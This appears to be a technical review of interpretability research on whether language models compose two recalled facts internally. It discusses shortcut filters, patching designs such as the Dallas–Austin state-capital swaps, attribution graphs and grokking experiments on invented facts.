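Composability was about three times lower on SOCRATES than on data that allows shortcuts. Shortcuts probably explain much of this difference, but perhaps not all. Names that appear together tend to be famous, so removing those pairs leaves questions about less familiar entities. A model may retrieve both facts about an obscure person well enough to answer two separate questions, but too weakly to combine them. The filter also changes the proportions of the composition types, and these proportions matter a great deal.

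| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Share of dataset | Latent composability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% |
| Anything else | 91 | 1.3% | (included in total) |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% |

The total almost entirely reflects performance on questions about years. Weighted by their share of the dataset, the two main groups contribute about 6.5 and 1.9 percentage points, which already add up to 8.4. On a dataset with equal numbers of year and country questions and nothing else, the same model would have scored about 45%.

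The filter itself is probably a large part of why so few country questions remain. If the bridge is a person's birth country, the answer might be its capital or anthem, and documents about the person are likely to mention some of these. If the bridge is a birth year, the answer might be someone who won a prize that year. The winner has little connection to a person born that year, so the two names seldom appear in the same document and the question passes the filter.

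A search for a circuit over the whole SOCRATES dataset would therefore mostly average over year questions, which the model usually gets wrong, and some of its few correct answers to these could be lucky guesses. A model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to combine facts reliably on the country questions, but there are at most 166 of them, so a success rate of 82.6% would provide at most 137 correct answers. Even with all 166 questions, the margin of error on the 82.6% is about six percentage points in each direction, and it would be wider if many questions share the same few countries.

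It is not clear why models did so much better with countries. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that exposure during pretraining explains the difference, but they did not test this.

### Sorting correct answers by mechanism

Yang, Sun and colleagues kept shortcut questions instead of filtering them out, so that they could compare the model's internal activity on them with its activity on questions that seem to require reasoning. They took their questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and the hand-written prompts of Sakarvadia and colleagues, with some additions, and put them all into the same relations-first template.

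They recognise three types of shortcut. They test for two of them by masking parts of the prompt, much like the deletion tests, and checking whether the correct answer remains. If it remains when the subject is masked, the model is guessing from the relations. If it remains when only the subject is left, the model is using a head–answer association. The third type is an exact match, in which the model has memorised the wording of the whole prompt. To find these, they replace words with synonyms and flag the question if the answer changes. This test is useful because neither deletion nor a search for pairs of names is aimed at memorised wording. However, it may also flag some questions that the model answers by reasoning, because an unusual synonym can still cause an error.

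A question goes into the latent reasoning set only if it has no detected shortcut, has a single correct answer, and the model knows both facts. The model must also name the expected bridge when asked to reason step by step. For LLaMA 2 7B, the 4,728 questions divided as follows:

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: exact match | 132 | 2.8% |
| Shortcut: guess from the relations | 728 | 15.4% |
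| Shortcut: head–answer association | 1,018 | 21.5% |
| Latent reasoning | 328 | 6.9% |
| In neither set | 2,522 | 53.3% |

The proportions were similar in the other seven models, which included Pythia and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Shortcuts made up 35 to 47% of questions, and 6 to 10% met the criteria for latent reasoning. More than half of LLaMA's questions were in neither set, so the comparison leaves out ambiguous questions and covers two fairly clear groups.

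Blocking attention from the final position to the head entity, a standard method, did little to separate the two groups. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that it lowered the probability of the answer by 40 to 50% at the peak in both groups, with only a slight difference in layers. We should expect this, because the model needs the Eiffel Tower's name whether it retrieves France first or produces Paris directly.

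The contents of the hidden state at the head entity were more informative. Their measure, the Attribute Rate Ratio or ARR, works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of the head entity and apply the logit lens.
2. Keep the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens.
3. Retrieve Wikipedia paragraphs about the bridge. The share of the 1,000 tokens that appear in those paragraphs is the bridge's attribute rate, AR(bridge).
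4. Calculate AR(answer) in the same way from paragraphs about the answer.
5. Calculate ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer)) over a window of layers. A positive value counts as latent reasoning, and zero or a negative value counts as a shortcut.

For LLaMA 2 7B, the average rates on the latent reasoning set were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, which gives a natural log ratio, log(58/38), of about 0.42. On the shortcut set they were 5% and 35%, which gives about −1.95. The rate for the bridge was more than ten times higher on the latent reasoning set, while the rate for the answer was nearly the same on both.

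ARR's classification agreed with the labels from the masking and chain-of-thought filters for 90.3% of LLaMA's shortcut questions and 87.8% of its latent reasoning questions, and the figures for other models were similar. These labels may be wrong, because nobody knows which mechanism the model actually used. For example, naming France in a written explanation does not prove that a model computes France when it answers directly. Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the limited verification of their measure.

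An accuracy of about 90% is also less impressive when shortcuts greatly outnumber the cases of interest. ARR would wrongly classify about 182 of LLaMA's 1,878 shortcut questions as latent reasoning and correctly identify about 288 of the 328 questions in the latent reasoning set. If an experimenter selected every question with a positive ARR, only about 61% of them would carry the latent reasoning label, even before counting the 2,522 questions that belong to neither set. ARR might help to rank questions for closer inspection, but it cannot replace the filters.

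The measure is more credible because it changed as expected when a shortcut was deliberately trained into a model. LLaMA 2 7B was fine-tuned on text that puts heads and answers together, such as the Eiffel Tower question followed by a statement that Paris is the capital. On the latent reasoning set, the attribute rate then fell from 58% to 27% for the bridge, but only from 38% to 37% for the answer. The result also supports the reasoning behind the co-occurrence filter, since training on text that pairs the two names was enough to change how the model represented the question.

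In the other, they lowered the scores of bridge-related tokens in the hidden state, slightly raised the scores of tokens related to the head entity, and converted the result back into a hidden state. This lowered the probability of the correct answer on the latent reasoning set. The natural control is to make the same change on shortcut questions, where it should have little effect.

They also tested what happens when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A model that reasons through the bridge should change its final answer when the prompt gives a false bridge, while a model with a direct association can keep its answer. When the prompt placed William W. Blair's birthplace in Beijing, the model still correctly named the county where he was born. But when the prompt placed Callum McManaman's birth in France, the model changed its answer about the borough he was born in. For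 LLaMA 2 7B, ARR was negative for 77% of the questions it still answered correctly after a false statement, compared with 54% of those whose answers changed. The difference is in the expected direction, but 54% is a high rate of apparent shortcuts for questions where a false first fact changed the answer. Some of the false statements may have changed the answer without any two-hop reasoning, for instance by making a wrong place name more prominent.

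### Scores of newer models

The SOCRATES scores come from an earlier generation of models, and the two-hop scores in a more recent test are higher. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning mode switched off, so they answered without a chain of thought. The questions combine one to six Wikidata facts, with 200 chains of each length. As in SOCRATES, a question counts for a model only if the model can answer every single-fact question in the chain.

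When the models had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, at most 12% of four-hop questions and 2 to 6% of six-hop questions. Detkov and colleagues also tested the models with the facts stated in the prompt, using invented names for every entity and 16 decoy chains with the same relations so that neither memory nor a guess from the relations would help. All three models then answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. The models can therefore follow a short chain in a single step when they can read the links, but they have difficulty combining facts they have to recall.

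The datasets are too different to conclude that latent reasoning has improved several times over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.4% to the 37 to 64% of 2026. Claude's score on country questions alone, 82.6%, is higher than any of the three newer models' two-hop scores, so the mix of questions could produce a large difference even if nothing had changed in the models.

Detkov and colleagues use different filters. They remove a chain if Wikidata directly links two of its non-adjacent entities. This would exclude a question about the country of Roberto Benigni's birthplace, because Wikidata also links him directly to Italy through his citizenship. They also remove a chain if a later entity appears in the name of an earlier one, as when a chain goes from the University of Warsaw to Warsaw. They do not search training text or delete parts of the question.

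One of their example questions is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" Wikidata presumably has no direct link between the film and 1946, but biographies of Steven Spielberg routinely include both, so the question would very probably fail the SOCRATES filter. An unknown part of the 37 to 64% may come from such associations. Running the newer models on SOCRATES and separating the results by bridge type would give a much better measure of progress since 2024.

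## Which prompt pairs separate composition from two ordinary fact lookups?

A question can pass every filter without revealing how the model answers it. A model that answers "Austin" to the Dallas question may have found Texas and then used it to find the capital, which is composition. It may instead have looked up the capital directly from the city. Or it may have done two unconnected lookups, retrieving Texas because Dallas is strongly associated with it and Austin through a separate association. Experimenters try to tell these cases apart by comparing the two-hop prompt with prompts that differ from it in one respect. They look for something that is absent when the model answers single-hop questions.

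### What could be absent from single-hop answering

The model might have components that it uses only for two-hop questions. Disabling an attention head of this kind would damage the model's answer to the two-hop Dallas question but not its answers to the partner questions, "The state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of Texas is".

Alternatively, the model might use its ordinary single-fact components in a particular order, with the MLPs that turn Dallas into Texas in earlier layers than the MLPs that turn Texas into Austin. A list of the components involved would then be the same whether the model composed the facts or did two unconnected lookups.

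A third possibility is a new route between components. When a prompt names Texas, the second lookup can start from the token "Texas". When the prompt has only "the state containing Dallas", the second lookup has to start from a result the model computed, and some connection has to deliver that result. The model in the *Identity Bridge* experiment failed at this connection. Every component along the route may also be active on single-hop questions, so only a search over edges would find the route.

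### Why subtracting circuits is not enough

Subtracting the circuits for the first-hop and second-hop questions from the circuit for the two-hop question can remove the components that compose the facts. In a made-up example, an MLP in layer 6 turns Dallas into Texas, an attention head in layer 12 carries the result to the final position, and an MLP in layer 18 turns Texas into Austin. The first-hop question uses the layer 6 MLP and the head, and the second-hop question uses the head and the layer 18 MLP. Subtracting both circuits leaves nothing, although the model does compose the facts. Kim and colleagues' head score has a milder form of this problem, since it marks down any head that also matters for the second-hop question.

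Subtraction can also leave too many components. If every word is one token, "The capital of Texas is" has five tokens, with the name fourth, and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has eight, with the name seventh. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the same neuron at two token positions as separate nodes, so the prompts would match only in their first three tokens. Almost everything after that would seem specific to the two-hop question, including components that only process the longer phrase.

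Single-hop prompts of the same length remove part of this problem:

| Prompt | Lookups needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | both | Austin |
| "The capital of the state called Texas is" | second only | Austin |
| "The name of the state containing Dallas is" | first only | Texas |

All three have eight tokens, with the name at token 7 and "is" at token 8, so an experimenter can patch between them position by position. "Called" has to replace "containing" because "containing" expresses the first relation. The controls sound slightly unnatural, so the experimenter should check that the model answers them correctly. Shared components can still cancel when the lengths match, so these prompts are more useful for patching than for subtraction.

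### A contrast that isolates the wrong process

Two prompts can match almost perfectly and still give a misleading circuit. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example from MIB, an earlier benchmark that corrupts multiple-choice prompts by changing the option labels from (A), (B), (C) and (D) to (1), (2), (3) and (4). The question and the options stay the same, so the model interprets the question and recalls the answer in much the same way in both runs. According to Wu and Barez, the resulting circuits consist mainly of edges that match labels. They don't measure this, but we should expect it, since patching detects only what differs between the prompts.

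Their own corrupted prompts keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This is a better contrast because only the clean prompt contains the information needed to choose. However, a model can still favour the correct option without seeing the question, for example because it prefers options in certain positions. On one marketing question, the probability of the correct option exceeded the average of the others by 0.96 with the question and 0.53 without it. A circuit search on this pair could explain only the 0.43 difference.

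A search for a two-hop circuit would fail in the same way if the corrupted prompt kept the question about Dallas but added an instruction to answer in capital letters. The output would change, and a circuit could reproduce that change faithfully without containing either lookup.

### The state-capital grid

A better set of contrasts changes one fact or relation at a time. Dallas and Houston are both in Texas, whose capital is Austin, and Oakland is in California, whose capital is Sacramento. The experimenter runs "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replaces the hidden state at "Dallas" (token 7) in a middle layer with the hidden state at the city name in another prompt, the donor. In the row that changes the second relation, the donor asks for the state flower, which is the bluebonnet in Texas.

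| Change | Donor prompt | Output if the model composes | Output under direct lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, same state | "The capital of the state containing Houston is" | Austin | Austin |
| State | "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Second relation | "The flower of the state containing Dallas is" | Austin, or bluebonnet if both lookups are already complete | Austin, or bluebonnet if the lookup is already complete |
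| State named outright | "The capital of California is" | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Single-hop prompt of matched length | "The capital of the state called California is" | Sacramento | Sacramento |

None of these outputs distinguishes between the two mechanisms. Replacing Dallas with Houston keeps the state and capital the same, so the answer should not change under either mechanism. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the answer, which gives a circuit search a behaviour to explain, but the city, state and capital all change together.

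Changing the second relation shows whether the model has computed the final answer by token 7. If the output becomes "bluebonnet", the donor's hidden state already contained that answer, which the model could have reached by either mechanism. If the output stays "Austin", the hidden state may have contained Texas or only Dallas.

A donor prompt that names California doesn't separate composition from direct lookup, even though it contains no city. Overwriting the whole hidden state also removes Dallas from that position, so the model is in effect answering a single-hop question about California. It could output "Sacramento" here even if it always answers questions about cities by direct lookup. That result would show that the second lookup can start from this position and layer, which composition requires, but not that it normally starts there. The same predictions apply to the prompt of matched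 length, which avoids moving a hidden state from token 4 to token 7.

The Oakland patch is ambiguous for the same reason as the swap between "Halo" and "Imagine". By a middle layer, the hidden state at token 7 may encode Oakland as well as California, and even Sacramento, so later layers could produce "Sacramento" through either a direct lookup from the city or a second hop from the state.

### Making the city and the state disagree

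Composition and direct lookup predict different answers only when the city and the state don't match. If the model represents Dallas but represents its state as California, composition predicts "Sacramento" and direct lookup predicts "Austin". A prompt could falsely claim that Dallas is in California, but the model could then get "California" from the text, so the experimenter has to create the mismatch inside the model.

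One way is to estimate the difference between the two states from many cities:

1. Collect the hidden states at the name for Dallas, Houston and other Texas cities, and for Oakland and other Californian cities.
2. Use prompts that ask for the state's flower or name, so that the capitals are not the requested answers.
3. Average each group and subtract the Texas average from the Californian one. Features of individual cities mostly cancel out, leaving a difference d.
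4. Add d to the hidden state in the Dallas capital run, so that h becomes h + d.

The Houston and flower prompts are useful, although neither separates the mechanisms by itself. The method can still fail if the model associates Californian cities with Sacramento regardless of the question, because d would then include the capital.

Disabling components provides two further tests:

| Test | If the model composes | Under direct lookup | Outcome that fails to separate them |
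|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between California and Texas to the Dallas run | Sacramento | Austin | Some other output, because the change may simply have damaged the run |
| Find components that turn Texas into Austin when the prompt names Texas, then disable them in the Dallas run | "Austin" becomes less likely | "Austin" is unaffected | "Austin" becomes less likely, but the components promote capitals in general |
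| Find components that matter for the Dallas capital question, disable them and ask for the state flower | The flower answer suffers if they supply Texas | The flower answer is unaffected | Answers about Dallas itself, such as its mayor, suffer too |

In each case, a model that uses both mechanisms would give an intermediate result, so the tests should record probabilities as well as the top answer.

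### Substitutions in TwoHopFact

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* tests the two hops separately in LLaMA 2 models. Its dataset, TwoHopFact, pairs each of 45,595 two-hop prompts, which cover 52 composition types, with a single-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. For example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" is paired with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

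To test the first hop, the experimenters measure how strongly the model represents the bridge. Their entity recall score uses the hidden state h where the bridge's description ends:

EntRec(h) = log softmax(LayerNorm(h) W), read at the first token of the bridge's name

LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and W is its output matrix, so the score is the logit lens log probability of "Stevie". They compare the score on the original prompt with the score after one of two substitutions:

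- **Entity substitution** replaces "the singer of 'Superstition'" with "the singer of 'Thriller'".
- **Relation substitution** replaces it with "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

The model passes if the score for Stevie Wonder is higher on the original prompt. It would pass 50% of the time by chance.

The two substitutions rule out different explanations. A model that recalls Stevie Wonder whenever it reads "Superstition" will pass the entity test regardless of the question. That association should not help it pass the relation test, where the song stays the same. Passing the relation test is therefore better evidence of a first hop, although "a plagiarist of" is an odd phrase and may lower the score for other reasons.

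For the second hop, the experimenters measure whether a stronger representation of the bridge makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like its single-hop partner. Let p₂ and p₁ be the output distributions for the two-hop and single-hop prompts. The consistency score is the negative average of their two cross-entropies:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Pᵢ log Qᵢ

CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

A higher score generally means more similar predictions. The prompts need not have the same length, because the score compares only their outputs. The experimenters then move h a small distance in the direction that most increases entity recall:

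h′ = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

They calculate the derivative of the consistency score with respect to α at α = 0, and the model passes if it is positive. The chance rate is again 50%, and a test on a randomly initialised model gave a matching result. This is a milder version of the disagreement test, since it strengthens "Stevie" without changing the song in the prompt.

| Share of prompts passed, at the best layer | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
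|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation substitution | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Evidence for the first hop became clearer in larger models, but evidence for the second did not. The 7B model passed both tests on up to 46% of prompts with entity substitution and 38% with relation substitution, compared with 25% by chance. The rate with relation substitution rose to 43% in the 70B model.

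The 25% baseline makes these combined results look stronger than they are. If the two tests were independent, a model that passed one on 71% of prompts and the other on 64% would pass both on about 45%, close to the 46% observed. For relation substitution in the 7B model, the same calculation gives about 40%, slightly more than the observed 38%. The calculation is rough because the peaks may come from different layers, but the combined figures provide little evidence that success on one hop is correlated with success on the other.

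The rates also vary widely between composition types. For questions that ask for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second-hop rate was 84%, 89% and 82% in the three models. With entity substitution, 12 of the 52 types had a combined rate above 64% in the 70B model.

A pass depends only on the direction of the change, so a tiny increase in consistency counts as much as a large one. A model could pass on most prompts while relying almost entirely on direct lookup for its answers. According to the study, the pathway it tests may not be the one that largely determines the output, and examining one layer at a time might underestimate latent reasoning. TwoHopFact gives evidence that a two-step pathway exists for some types of question, but it doesn't show how much the answers depend on that pathway.

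### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) created a mismatch between the city and the state in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin".

They first built a substitute for the model's MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. Its 30 million features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at a time. They then calculated an attribution graph, which estimates how the active features influence each other and the output on a single prompt, and simplified it by grouping related features by hand. In the simplified graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to Austin.

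Because the graph describes the substitute model, they tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and the features that promote "Austin", but had little effect on the features that promote capitals in general. Claude then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

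The Dallas result does not distinguish composition from direct lookup, because both need the city. The "capital" result is more useful because it shows that Claude's representation of Texas does not depend much on being asked for a capital.

For the main test, they obtained California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group. Claude answered "Sacramento", as composition predicts. The Oakland graph had separate groups for Oakland, California and the output "Sacramento", so this swap is much more selective than copying a whole hidden state. The test still depends on accurate grouping, since a feature labelled "California" could carry some information about Oakland or Sacramento.

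Lindsey and colleagues tried similar swaps with other places, and sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt activates.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that Claude's two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in this example. The result of swapping Texas features for California features is compatible with this, because a strong California signal could outweigh a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The top answer after the swap therefore does not show how much each path normally contributes. Setting the Texas features to zero, instead of a negative value, and measuring the remaining probability of "Austin" would give a better estimate, though it could still overstate the direct path because the transcoder may miss part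 of the model's representation of Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues also chose the Dallas prompt from among their successes. They report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same swap across all 50 states

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the swap to every ordered pair of US states, 2,450 in all. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and one city for each state. An automatic procedure sorted features into groups for the city, the state and the capital by checking which words activated them across several related prompts. For each pair, they suppressed the original features and amplified the new ones, in seven combinations:

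| Features swapped | Pairs where the new capital appeared |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| State and city | 15.8% |
| Capital and city | 15.9% |
| All three | 31.5% |

The state-only swap is the closest to a disagreement test because it leaves the original city's features alone. It produced the new capital in about a quarter of pairs, which direct lookup does not predict. Swapping the capital's features doesn't help distinguish composition from direct lookup, since it promotes the answer itself and should work under either mechanism. The 43.6% result for swapping state and capital together is uninformative for the same reason.

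Their headline success rate of 72.8% tests composition less directly, because it counts a pair as successful if any of the seven combinations worked, after a search for a better intervention strength where needed. Random features, matched for number and layer and given the same search, succeeded in 0.7% of pairs. The difference shows that the feature groups contain relevant information, but many of the successes may have needed the capital's features.

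We can't treat the 76% of pairs where the state-only swap failed as evidence of direct lookup. Replacing the city in the prompt should change the answer under both mechanisms, but swapping the city's features changed it in only 8.3% of pairs, so the swap evidently did not reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. Adding the city to the state swap also lowered the success rate from 24.1% to 15.8%, which neither mechanism predicts. The default strength was probably too high. Birardi and Paulo amplified new features by a factor of 20, but when they searched for better values, most successes were near 2.4 or 6.9.

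The scoring rule may count some wrong answers as correct because it accepts any continuation that contains the first token of the target capital. For Oklahoma City, that token is probably "Oklahoma", so naming only the state would count.

### State capitals at the level of neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without training a transcoder. They used 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and no corrupted prompts. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on the sum of the five highest output logits. This method can be used on questions that have no natural contrast, but a neuron can score highly for any contribution to those logits, even one unrelated to Texas.

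For the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those from Claude, even though the model and the units of analysis are different. This agreement would be more surprising if an automatic method had produced the groups.

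They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, although its Dallas neurons were untouched. This favours composition, since a direct lookup from Dallas should have kept producing "Austin".

However, the evidence does not clearly separate the city from the state. The Dallas group has only two neurons. One responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so both might represent the state or region more than the city. Running the question with Houston in place of Dallas would help check this, because neurons that behave the same way for both cities do not identify Dallas.

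Automatic grouping can make composition even harder to distinguish from direct lookup. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up that describes such circuits automatically, found a group in the same model that it labelled "Dallas Texas". Steering this group left "Austin" at 52.7% probability and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Steering several weaker groups left "Austin" at about 94 to 97%. The combined group affects the answer, but both composition and direct lookup predict this effect.

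Arora and colleagues also examined one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, across all 50 questions. Scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron therefore affects whether the model answers "Austin" or "Texas". It probably does the same for a single-hop question about the capital of Texas, since its description refers to state capitals in general. If so, it is part of ordinary fact lookup and does not distinguish composition from it.

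Features for the bridge are common in these graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group for the bridge in 97 of the graphs, and manual checks found bridge features in two of the other three. The Texas features are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the Dallas question, but a graph can contain both bridge features and a direct path.

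### Testing the route between the lookups

The graphs leave out much of the third possibility, a new route that carries the bridge to the second lookup. Lindsey and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo, and Arora and colleagues all hold attention patterns fixed when they trace a circuit. Their graphs can show information that attention moves between positions, but not why the model attends to the position that holds Texas. Birardi and Paulo suggest that this omission may explain some of their failed swaps.

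The prompts "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state called Texas is" have the same length, and in both the final "is" can attend to the name at token 7. An experimenter can block this connection in one attention head at a time and measure the effect on the model's prediction of "Austin". A head that matters for both prompts may be part of ordinary lookup. A head that matters only for the Dallas prompt might carry Texas, the bridge entity the model has computed, or it might carry Dallas to a direct lookup of the capital.

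If blocking the head also prevents the model from completing "The name of the state containing Dallas is" with "Texas", the head probably carries either the city or the result of the first hop. The experimenter can then change only the state information that the head carries, from Texas to California. If the model now answers the Dallas capital question with "Sacramento" while its answers to questions about Dallas itself stay the same, the head passes the bridge entity, the state, to the second lookup.

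## What can be learned from invented facts?

Even in a well-designed test on Dallas and Austin, the experimenter doesn't know what the model read about the two cities during training. With invented facts, the experimenter knows every fact the model saw, how often it saw each one, and whether two facts ever appeared together. Suppose one training document states that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one states that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No document states where Russ's spouse was born, so a model that can name the city did not read the answer directly. If the experimenter assigned the cities at random, the model cannot do well by guessing either.

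A model can memorise answers to two-hop questions even when the facts are invented, because experimenters often include some of these questions and their answers in the training data to teach the model to combine facts. The useful evidence that it can combine facts therefore comes from its answers to two-hop questions that the experimenters left out of training.

There are three ways to give a model invented facts:

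| Design | Where the facts are | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model from scratch | in the weights | the model may not resemble a large language model |
| Fine-tune a pretrained model | in the weights, alongside pretrained knowledge | fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining |
| State the facts in the prompt | in the text the model is reading | the model does not have to recall anything |

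### Training a small model from scratch

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a random network of facts with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to randomly chosen entities. Every entity and relation was a single token with no meaning outside the experiment. A single fact was a sequence of three tokens, and a composed (two-hop) fact was a sequence of four: head, first relation, second relation, answer.

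They split the 40,000 single facts into 95% that could appear in composed training facts and 5% that could not. I'll call these practised and held-out facts. The model learned every fact individually, but in training it never had to combine a held-out fact with another. One test used new combinations of practised facts, and another used combinations of two held-out facts.

The important setting was the ratio of composed facts to single practised facts in the training data:

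φ = composed training facts / single practised facts

At φ = 7.2, there are 273,600 composed facts for 38,000 single ones, or about 38% of the roughly 722,000 possible combinations. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations was only 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. A higher ratio of composed to single facts made it happen sooner, and at φ = 18 the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not speed it up. On combinations of held-out facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

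Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit with the logit lens and activation patching, using 300 training examples at φ = 9. They found a two-step route:

1. The lower layers combine the head with the first relation. By layer 5, the hidden state at the first relation's position contains the bridge.
2. The second relation stays at its own position until layer 5.
3. The upper layers combine the bridge with the second relation and produce the answer.

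The logit lens showed the bridge at layer 5 throughout grokking, even at the start, when the model could barely answer new combinations. At that stage, patching the state that held the bridge had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably looking up most composed facts directly. The logit lens alone would not have shown that the model was hardly using the bridge.

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much each mechanism has to store. At φ = 7.2, memorising everything means storing 313,600 facts: 40,000 single and 273,600 composed. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the mechanism that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts.

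The circuit needs two copies of the facts because a transformer runs through its layers only once. By the time it has found the bridge, it has passed the lower layers, so the second fact must also be available in the upper ones. Training never required the model to use a held-out fact as a second hop, so there was no training pressure to store a copy in the upper layers. When the model failed on held-out facts, layer 5 still contained the correct bridge.

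A comparison task supports this account. The model had to predict which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, such as age. It can look up both values at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. The model succeeded on this task with held-out facts.

### Which held-out fact causes the failure?

Because both facts in the failed test were held out, the result does not show which one was responsible. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same numbers of entities and relations, and added tests with one held-out fact:

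| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | about 100% |
| held-out | practised | over 80% |
| practised | held-out | near zero |
| held-out | held-out | near zero |

The model fails when the second fact is held out. The proposed explanation is a mismatch between layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which learning that fact on its own did not train them to do.

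They tested this by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8. Blocking attention from the second relation's position to the bridge reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero, but blocking attention from the relation's position to the entity had little effect on single facts. They also took a fully trained model and trained only its upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. Accuracy on both failing tests rose substantially, although the model still saw no composed facts that used the held-out ones. I find this second test more convincing because it supplies what is missing according to the explanation.

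They also built a looped model, which passes its input through the same four layers twice, so that one copy of a fact can serve both hops. Accuracy rose to as much as 97% with a held-out second fact and 84% with two held-out facts. The looped model's hidden state for a computed bridge closely resembled its state for the same entity given as input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model.

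Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by estimating how much information their models stored. Earlier research had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people who had 17 relations to one another, such as "boss" and "mother". For 1,000 people, and ignoring names and other properties, the storage needed would be roughly:

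| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once (17 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,000) | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

When the models answered directly, the results best fitted the assumption that they store each fact twice. When they wrote out a chain of thought, the results suggested that they store each fact once, presumably because a model can reuse the same layers after writing the bridge. This evidence is indirect, because the calculation assumes a limit of 2 bits per parameter, and the models that Johnston and colleagues trained on single facts stored only about 1.6. The researchers also failed to recover the bridge with trained probes, even though the models generalised as a two-step mechanism would. Failing to decode a bridge is therefore weak evidence that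 a model doesn't compute one.

### Stating the facts in the prompt

Prompts that state both facts are much easier to make, but they test a different retrieval process. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used templates that state two facts, such as "species A is in genus B" and "genus B is part of family C", with artificial names in place of the letters, and asked for the family of A. LLaMA 2 7B could do this when the prompt contained one chain. Adding a second, unrelated chain halved the probability of the correct answer, as if the model were choosing between the two families at random.

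To find out how a model could solve the task, they trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains of meaningless tokens. It learned to search the prompt in three steps, one per layer:

1. Each fact's second entity picks up a copy of its first entity. The position of B now also contains A, and the position of C also contains B.
2. The A at the end of the prompt attends to the position that contains a copy of A, and picks up B.
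3. It then attends to the position that contains a copy of B, and picks up C.

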